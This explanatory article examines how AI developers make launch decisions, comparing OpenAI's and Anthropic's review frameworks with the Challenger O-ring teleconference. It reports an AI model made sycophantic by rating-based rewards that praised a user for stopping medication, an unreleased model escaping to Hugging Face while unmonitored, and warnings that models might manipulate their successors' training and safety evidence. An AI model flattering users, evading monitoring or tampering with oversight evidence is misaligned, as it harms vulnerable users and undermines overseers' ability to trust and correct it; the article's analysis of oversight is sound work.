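# Social dynamics of go or no-go decisions at AI product launches

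## What a go or no-go decision is and who makes it

A go or no-go decision is the choice to release a system now or to delay, restrict or cancel its release. The phrase is common in spaceflight, where controllers answer "go" or "no go" in turn before a launch. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice whenever they finish a chatbot, a coding agent or a new version of either. A group of people judges whether the system is ready, usually with a release date already set and always with incomplete evidence.

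The decision has more possible outcomes than yes or no. In a full release, all the intended users get the system at once. A staged release begins with few users or limited functions and widens if nothing goes wrong. The developer can also delay the launch, with or without a new date, or cancel the system. After a launch, the developer can often reverse it by returning to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback.

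The middle options let a reviewer with doubts ask for a smaller launch, which is easier to ask of colleagues than a cancellation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company applies to the most serious risks, allows for this. Reviewers who find the safeguards too weak can recommend "alternative deployment conditions". Possible safeguards include limiting access to trusted customers, or widening it step by step while staff watch for abuse.

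### The steps of a launch review

A launch review is the process, often ending in a meeting, in which people present evidence on readiness and make the go or no-go decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model, describes an ordinary review in detail. Engineers try out many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one candidate model. Before users see the캔didate, engineers run offline evaluations, which test it on a fixed set of prompts or tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model and report what they notice, in expert spot checks that OpenAI calls "vibe checks".

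Safety evaluations could stop a launch, but in spring 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those results more to track progress than to block releases. It tested whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack those models to find weaknesses.

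The last step was an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. An A/B test is a very small launch, since real people use the model before anyone has formally said "go". Somebody then weighs the results and signs off. OpenAI does not name the person or body that does this for an ordinary update, and writes only "we decided to launch".

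The list of tests has since grown. OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) also describes monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For severe harm, OpenAI runs a more formal procedure under its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it has set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at "Critical" opens a new route with no ready precedent. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The committee decides whether the model has reached a threshold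 or asks for deeper study, which may include laboratory work by outside evaluators.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the committee also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could come about, which safeguard blocks each route, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The committee can then recommend release, request more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or other conditions. Scores inform this process but don't settle it, because OpenAI leaves the finding on thresholds to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anything that influences a group's judgment can therefore affect the result.

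Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place go or no-go decisions within a general scheme for managing risk. An organisation first plans, which includes setting criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, and reduces those it cannot accept. A go or no-go decision belongs to the evaluation stage, so the people in the meeting apply a standard that somebody wrote earlier, when no launch depended on it. Ziosi and colleagues find that safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established schemes like this one, partly because the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

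### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

Under OpenAI's written policy, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and in doing so accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight and can review decisions and require reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

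The advisory group cannot stop a launch, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may decide without the group. The company does document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

It is less clear how much the board committee can do alone. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The framework from two months later lets the committee see the process and gives it the right to review, but describes the board as the body that may reverse a decision. Both can be true, since the committee is part of the board, but a worried reviewer would want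 to know which of them can halt a launch on the day.

This arrangement still seems to hold in late 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the rules on deployment. It describes the Safety and Security Committee as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and gives the board of an Irish subsidiary oversight for European purposes. In August, OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But the company was still applying it on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model the company's first Critical rating. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the framework.

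According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whether the team still exists affects who prepares the evidence for a launch decision, but not the chief executive's right to decide.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on a different document. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8, the company publishes Risk Reports on its models. A Risk Report covers what the models can do, how they might cause catastrophe and which protections are in place, and gives Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying them. The first version of the policy worked more like a pass-or-fail test. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the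 AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

Anthropic aims to have credible outsiders review these reports. In April 2026, it authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. It also formalised a duty to brief the trust regularly. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement for the industry would probably be for third parties to judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, but it still describes its own policy as a "voluntary framework".

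### Two errors and a cut-off

Whoever makes the decision can err by releasing a system that is not ready (a wrong launch) or by holding back one that is (a needless delay). Wrong launches tend to be discovered, but needless delays seldom are, because nobody learns how the system would have behaved.

A little arithmetic shows how the two errors pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the system is not ready, *H* the loss from a wrong launch, and *D* the loss from a needless delay. Launching then costs *pH* on average, and holding back costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Launching is the better choice when

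*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, or, rearranged, *p* < *D*/(*H* + *D*).

Suppose a wrong launch would be 19 times as bad as a needless delay, so that *H* = 19 and *D* = 1. The cut-off is 1/20, and the group should launch only if it puts the chance of unreadiness below 5%. If a deadline approaches and delay seems three times as bad, *D* rises to 3 and the cut-off to 3/22, or 13.6%. A group that puts *p* at 10% for the same system in both cases should wait in the first (an expected loss of 1.9 from launching against 0.9 from waiting) and launch in the second (1.9 against 2.7).

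The higher cut-off is correct if missing the deadline would really do three times as much harm. If the deadline only makes delay feel worse, the group is making a mistake by taking a risk it would have refused a month earlier.

Social pressure can also change the other two quantities. If people with doubts keep quiet, the group's estimate of *p* might slip from 10% to 4%, and the group would then launch even under the strict cut-off of 5%. If a run of successful launches has made failure look less serious, the group might put *H* at 9 when it is really 19, which would double the cut-off from 5% to 10%.

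This formula is illustrative, and no company is known to use it. It allows only two options, assumes that correct decisions cause no losses, and needs a value for *p* that no test gives directly. Still, the companies' own rules consider both wrong launches and needless delays. OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, accepting some needless precaution to reduce wrong launches. The Preparedness Framework, however, asks the Safety Advisory Group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Anthropic argues for another factor in *D*. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the delay may make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

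The frameworks cover stakes far larger than 19 to 1. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If *H* is 999 times *D*, the cut-off is 0.1%. No review can estimate *p* that precisely, so for the worst harms the outcome depends heavily on how a group treats a danger it can neither confirm nor rule out.

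### How AI launches differ from rocket launches

A rocket launch succeeds or fails within minutes, in public, whereas a language model fails some of the time, for some people, and can answer the same request well once and badly later. If a fault appears in one out of 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a one in ten chance of finding it, but a service with a million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times daily. A clean test result can therefore be honestly reported and still provide little evidence about rare faults.

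AI developers also decide far more often. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with its own review. The Preparedness Framework does not require a full investigation of every change, which would be slow. It applies where a release could plausibly reach a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. This saves work, but reviewers must first recognise that a change is large enough to need a new assessment.

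Many AI releases can be reversed, unlike a rocket launch. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o. A quick rollback lowers *H*, so a group that can count on one may reasonably launch with more doubt. But a rollback helps only if somebody notices the fault in time, and it does not undo what users have already done on bad advice. It also does not work for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) the developer has published for download, because copies stay on other people's computers.

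The remaining difference is timing, because an AI system can do harm before anyone proposes to launch it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A review of whether the model was ready for the public would have come too late. OpenAI monitored its models internally but concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Constantin reported that the model that escaped was running unmonitored. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

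OpenAI responded with no-go decisions that launch reviews do not normally cover. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, using computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security, so *D* was not small here either.

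AI companies use their own models heavily, and Anthropic warns that these models might come to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to assess their safety. Launch reviewers could then follow every step correctly and still base their decision on false information. Anthropic presents this as a possibility to guard against, so it supports early decisions less strongly than the Hugging Face breach, which harmed an outside company.

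The companies' rules already cover some of what happens before launch. The Preparedness Framework covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not a release is planned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates three stages: research, which calls for containment; internal use, which calls for tests and close monitoring; and public access, which calls for protection against misuse at scale. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

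## Which evidence counts and who has to prove what

If a developer must produce a safety case before it continues a training run, the burden of proof is on the people who want to go ahead. Launch reviews normally start the same way. The developer presents evidence that the system is ready, and the launch waits if the evidence falls short. But the burden can gradually shift during a meeting, and the group's decision may then change even though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

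The less a group knows about a system's risks, the more its launch decision depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose reviewers can tell from the tests only that the chance of a serious failure is between 2% and 40%. They won't launch if someone must first show that the chance is below 5%, but they will if stopping the launch requires someone to show that the system will fail.

A review can also reverse itself when reviewers narrow what they accept as evidence. An engineer who has worked with a part for years may have good reasons to worry about it, but she can't make her case if her colleagues accept only figures and she has none. Both changes seem to have happened on one evening in January 1986, which the participants later described to investigators in detail.

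### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Each joint between segments was sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. If hot gas escaped past both, it could burn through the side of the booster. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters. The formal launch review for the shuttle Challenger, on January 15, had found no problem with them.

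On January 27, 1986, NASA postponed the Challenger launch until 9:38 the next morning because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The Rogers Commission's official inquiry report, *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), contains detailed testimony about the hours that followed.

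Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah met that afternoon and agreed that the cold was far outside their experience. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to prepare charts and recommend a launch temperature. He wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". In a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol raised its concerns with Marshall. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, understood that the company wanted a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions.

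The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that cold rubber hardens, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He worried that a stiff primary ring might fail too late for the secondary ring to back it up. The secondary ring would probably seal if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but probably not after 330 milliseconds, because the joint flexes under pressure.

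Boisjoly's main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, the coldest so far, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Afterwards he had found jet-black grease between the rings, which meant that hot gas had got past the primary ring (known as blow-by). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

The listeners at NASA did not like the engineers' advice against launching. Somebody pointed out that an October 1985 flight had also had blow-by, at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the blow-by on the cold flight had been much worse, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Lawrence Mulloy, his counterpart at Marshall, replied that the engineers' data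 did not change the grounds on which NASA had been flying. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol objected.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the private discussion lasted about 30. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, opened it by saying a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and he and three other managers made the decision.

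The managers had a technical argument. Thiokol had once tested O-rings with pieces cut out of them, and the rings still sealed with cuts 0.125 inches deep, more than twice the depth of the worst erosion in a joint of this type. Mason testified that this point had not come across clearly earlier in the evening. But the tests were old, and they measured how much rubber a ring could lose, while Boisjoly feared that an intact ring would seal too late.

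At about 11 p.m., Kilminster returned to the line and read out Thiokol's new position: the cold was a concern, but the data were inconclusive, and the company recommended launching. Reinartz asked for comments and heard none. McDonald argued with the NASA managers in Florida during the break and again after the call, but he had no say in the decision. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered resolved at his own level. Nobody had invited a safety or quality engineer to the teleconference, which surprised the Rogers Commission.

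Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after ignition, and all seven people on board died. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Boisjoly told the commission that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that night, as one of his colleagues put it, they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund explained his change of mind in the same way. In years of dealing with Marshall, he had always had to defend the claim that Thiokol was ready. This time he looked for proof that the motor would fail and did not have it: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He realised only days later that the roles had switched.

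They could not have met this demand even with perfect knowledge. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them did not fail.

Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) report that the participants still disputed whether the burden of proof had shifted. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, compared the call to an ordinary readiness review. Hardy thought it obvious that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours, and he told the Rogers Commission that anyone who wanted to speak could do so. McDonald testified to the commission that NASA directed Thiokol to reassess its data because NASA would not accept the 53°F limit. Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol had asked for the break itself. Mason said that the remarks from Marshall made little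 difference to him.

All of these people were testifying after a disaster, and most had a reason to shift the blame. Lund's account deserves more weight than the others because he was admitting his own mistake. It is also compatible with Hardy's, since Marshall's managers may have thought they were asking the usual hard questions while Thiokol's managers took them to mean that they had given the wrong answer. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, notes in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that this was Thiokol's only recommendation against a launch in 12 years, so neither side had much practice in handling one. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". NASA had begun inviting rival firms to bid for part of the booster work a month earlier.

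The shift was easier because NASA had no written release criterion (a condition a system must meet before release) for joint temperature. Mulloy could therefore treat 53°F as a new rule, invented on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights without it. He said that with such a rule, NASA might be unable to launch until April.

McDonald understood that Thiokol had earlier qualified the motor for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. Writing a criterion in advance is supposed to prevent such arguments, but this one did not because the two men disagreed about which temperature it applied to.

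Marshall also had evidence for its position. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring's history of the centre, points out that four motors fired on the ground at between 47°F and 52°F had shown no blow-by. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Thiokol's engineers explained away the ground firings by saying that workers had packed the joints' putty in a way that was impossible on Challenger. They discounted the warm flight with blow-by because its soot was lighter.

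Each side was stricter with the other's evidence than with its own. The deciding factor was that the managers could call the evidence as a whole inconclusive and still launch, when the usual rule would have required them to wait.

### What the flight record could have shown

Some of the missing figures were in the records of earlier flights. The Rogers Commission later sorted all 24 flights by O-ring temperature and counted those with erosion, blow-by or excessive heating.

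| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

On the night before the launch, the managers compared only the seven damaged flights. Four had been cool and three warm, and the damage showed no clear trend between 53°F and 75°F. They left out the 17 undamaged flights because those seemed to contain no information about the cause of damage. But all 17 had been warm. To find out whether cold makes damage more likely, one also has to know how many cold flights had no damage.

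If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300 (35 out of 10,626 possible combinations). That figure overstates the evidence a little, because a striking cutoff is easier to find after looking at the data, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Cherry's *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, reprints the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, and adds a comment. Without the flights that had no damaged O-rings, the data formed a rough U when plotted against temperature. The coldest flight had three damaged rings, the one at 75°F had two, and the flights in between had fewer. Cherry asks whether people would have spotted the trend toward more damage in the cold, even without the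 undamaged flights, if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

Dalal and his co-authors fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, here temperature, to data from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at launch. Postponing the launch until the temperature reached 60°F (16°C) would have reduced that probability to around 2%.

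In the previous section's notation, launching at 31°F had an expected loss of 0.13*H*, while waiting had an expected loss of 0.02*H* plus *D*, the loss from the delay. Launching was the better choice only if *D* was greater than 0.11*H*, meaning that a postponement was more than 11% as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. It is hard to imagine anyone at NASA defending that judgment if asked.

These estimates are weak because no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, so the statisticians had to extend their curve 22 degrees beyond the data, and because they knew from the accident which variable to study. But they asked a better question, namely what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe, and answered that it could only be a probability. A group that asks for a probability can act on a 13% chance of disaster, which a group that asks for proof of failure has to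 ignore.

### The dispute over the charts

Tufte blames the engineers for not making this pattern visible. They had a few hours to produce 13 charts for the call. The chart on earlier damage gave no temperatures, split the damage into six kinds of description and called the same rocket by three different names. In passages that Robison and colleagues quote, Tufte adds that 92% of the temperature data were missing. The engineers gave temperatures for only two flights, 53°F and 75°F, which invited the comparison that defeated their argument. Tufte's own score, which combines all types of damage, was 11 for the cold flight and 4 for the warm one. Tufte believes that if the engineers had shown a single graph of damage against temperature, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

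Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers did not have the data for such a graph. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much else, and had received nothing. They also think Tufte's graph measures the wrong things. It scores damage in general, whereas the engineers feared blow-by, because a ring that fails to seal can let through gas that destroys it very quickly. And it mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ a good deal: on the flight at 53°F, the air had been at 64°F. (The commission describes the temperatures in its own count as those of the O-rings, so this last objection may not affect the table above.)

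"Representation and Misrepresentation," a paper on the Challenger launch decision, argues that the engineers' case was simpler than the one Tufte attributes to them. They said that the joint design was flawed, that nobody fully understood why, and that NASA should not fly it in conditions so far from anything it had tried. They did not claim to have proved that cold causes blow-by, the leak of hot gas past the joint's seals. NASA had decided in the summer of 1985 to keep flying while Thiokol worked on a new joint, so the engineers felt they could not ask for a halt at all temperatures. They instead set their limit at the coldest temperature of any earlier launch.

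They also had some experimental support. In early 1985, Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In flight it had to seal within a fraction of a second. Marshall's managers believed that gas pressure would push even a stiff ring into place, and the successful ground firings gave them a reason to think so. But according to Dunar and Waring, Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about Thompson's result from the conclusions of a briefing for NASA headquarters in August 1985.

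Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this exchange, so his reply calls for some caution, but it is convincing on the question of blame. People can't fairly be faulted for not plotting data that they had requested and never received, and the commission held both NASA and Thiokol responsible for the missing analysis. Tufte is right about the method, and perhaps about its effect. Boisjoly said that Marshall's engineers would decide only on a "complete, fully documented, verifiable set of data". A table with 4 out of 4 in one row and 3 out of 20 in the other would have come much closer to that than photographs of soot. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped the launch. The managers had already heard a plain recommendation against it from the company that built the boosters, and had found reasons to set it aside.

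### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o raised a similar question about what counts as evidence, although far less was at stake in the launch. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced anger and doubts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples. In one, a person wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

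OpenAI traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the offline evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the launch review.

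The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ones, so the model would do well on them even if the training had gone too far. The test probably measured what users liked accurately, but it was not an independent check on the training.

Only the expert spot checks pointed the other way. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

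OpenAI describes the next decision as whether to withhold the update when the evaluations and the A/B test were favourable and the only objection came from these testers' "subjective flags". When the question is framed this way, the answer is nearly always to launch, because release is the default and doubters must justify an exception with evidence already labelled subjective. If the reviewers had asked whether anyone had shown that the new version did not flatter people, the answer would have been no, because they had no test for it.

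OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users, and now says this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison, who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the spot checks.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all intended users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it started the full rollback.

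### What OpenAI promised to change

On May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch reviews, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model at an early "alpha" stage. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The largest change was a promise to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking it. OpenAI said it would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B test looks good.

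The first group of promises is much easier to check than the second. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrections. The company had published only general summaries and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also had not disclosed what score would have been too low for release.

OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment shows that the company has since widened its testing, which fits its promise of better evaluations. A system card can likewise confirm that it now tests for sycophancy. But a longer list of tests does not show that a tester's unease can stop a launch. The best evidence for that would be a case in which the figures looked good, the testers objected and OpenAI delayed the launch. Companies rarely publicise such cases, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether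 OpenAI's promise on this point is still in force.

### When an impression should hold up a launch

At both Thiokol and OpenAI, experienced people had a warning that they could not quantify, and those in charge asked whether it was enough to stop the launch. The cases have little else in common. Thiokol's engineers had formally recommended against launching, based on a physical explanation and some experiments, and their managers overturned the recommendation within hours. OpenAI mentions no formal objection or reversal, and the warning that its model felt slightly off was much less specific than a prediction that it would applaud people for giving up their medication. The evidence missing at Thiokol was in NASA's existing flight data, which nobody had put together, whereas OpenAI had never run the relevant test.

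The Rogers Commission's account is also more reliable than OpenAI's. The commission publicly questioned people who contradicted one another. OpenAI wrote its own account and named nobody, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the testers objected more strongly than the word "felt" suggests.

More important, both cases are famous because they ended badly. There may have been many updates that felt wrong to a tester and turned out to be fine, but people rarely write post-mortems about those. This is the best reason for preferring measurements to impressions. An impression is also much harder to check than a measurement, which other people can repeat and correct, and a persuasive or senior colleague's hunch may count for more than it should. Testers may also dislike a new version because it is new. If any expression of unease could block a release, developers would hold back many good systems.

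Testers' hunches can be useful evidence even when most of their alarms are false. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the good ones. They will raise 40 justified alarms and 190 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 17%. If a wrong launch is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, the cut-off from the previous section is 5%, so the group should wait after an alarm. When the testers have no complaints, the chance falls to 1.3%, and the group can launch. But because five out of six alarms are false, a manager who has lived through a few dozen might well stop listening.

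An alarm is much weaker evidence if the testers also object to many good updates. If they feel uneasy about 60% of the good updates, an alarm raises the chance of a fault only to 6.6%. The group should still wait, but if a wrong launch were 14 times as bad as a needless delay, rather than 19, it should launch. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often a particular group of testers has been right. OpenAI's post-mortem gives no count of earlier alarms, true or false, so its new rule could be either a sensible correction or an overreaction to a single bad week.

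OpenAI does not propose to give up measuring, but it writes that staff should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing. It does not say how strong a tester's impression must be to block a launch. One reasonable reading is that a serious doubt should delay the launch long enough for a better test. In April 2025, the testers' unease could have prompted someone to check whether the new version agreed with users who were plainly mistaken. Georgetown Law lists public sets of questions made for this purpose. The check would have taken some work and perhaps a short delay, and it would have given the reviewers a figure to discuss.

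But asking worried people for figures is fair only if they have the means to get them. Boisjoly had been trying for months to get better data on cold O-rings. According to Dunar and Waring, he noted in his log on January 13, 1986, that tests requested in September were now scheduled for January. Two weeks later, NASA asked him by telephone to quantify his concerns.

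## How accepted faults lower the standard

The night before the Challenger launch, Lawrence Mulloy told Thiokol's engineers that their data did not change NASA's grounds for flying. But those grounds had already changed several times. According to the Rogers Commission, neither Thiokol nor NASA had originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. By the end of 1985, gas had damaged them on flight after flight, and both organisations considered the damage an acceptable risk.

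The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal. In the five-step cycle she describes, a sign of danger appears, the organisation officially acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, managers officially accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next sign appears, reviewers compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design. Each change in the standard may be small and well argued, and nobody may notice the total change.

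### The O-ring record from 1977 to 1985

In a 1977 pressure test, before the first shuttle flight, the booster joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. John Miller, who headed the solid rocket motor branch at Marshall, signed a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A year later he signed another, which called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to him. Thiokol did not change the design, and a NASA committee accepted the motor in 1980.

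The first erosion in flight came in November 1981, when hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. It was the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint, the type of joint that crews assembled at the launch site and that later failed on Challenger. Nobody raised the erosion at the headquarters review for the next flight.

Vaughan's whole cycle is visible in the spring of 1984. After a flight on February 3, engineers found erosion in both boosters. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began to track the problem. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Marshall therefore recorded in March that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". Headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and the shuttle took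 off on April 6. It came back with more erosion, but the reviewers now had a limit to compare it with.

| When | What engineers found | What reviewers accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | | No hot gas on the O-rings |
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion in one field joint | No discussion at the next headquarters review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in both boosters | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
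| January 1985 | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat damage to a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; 0.032 inches of erosion on its backup | A waiver for each later flight |

The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches was less than 6%, and the design did not allow for this damage. In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman objected to treating such a margin as a safety factor. He argued that if a bridge is supposed to carry a load without cracking and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the engineers can't claim a safety factor of three, because the crack shows that they don't understand the bridge.

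In April 1985, a ring in the nozzle joint eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum, which should have settled the matter. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed. He and his colleagues concluded that this ring had never been able to seal, and that the pressure used in the leak check before launch had been too low to reveal the problem. They raised it and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was at least suspect.

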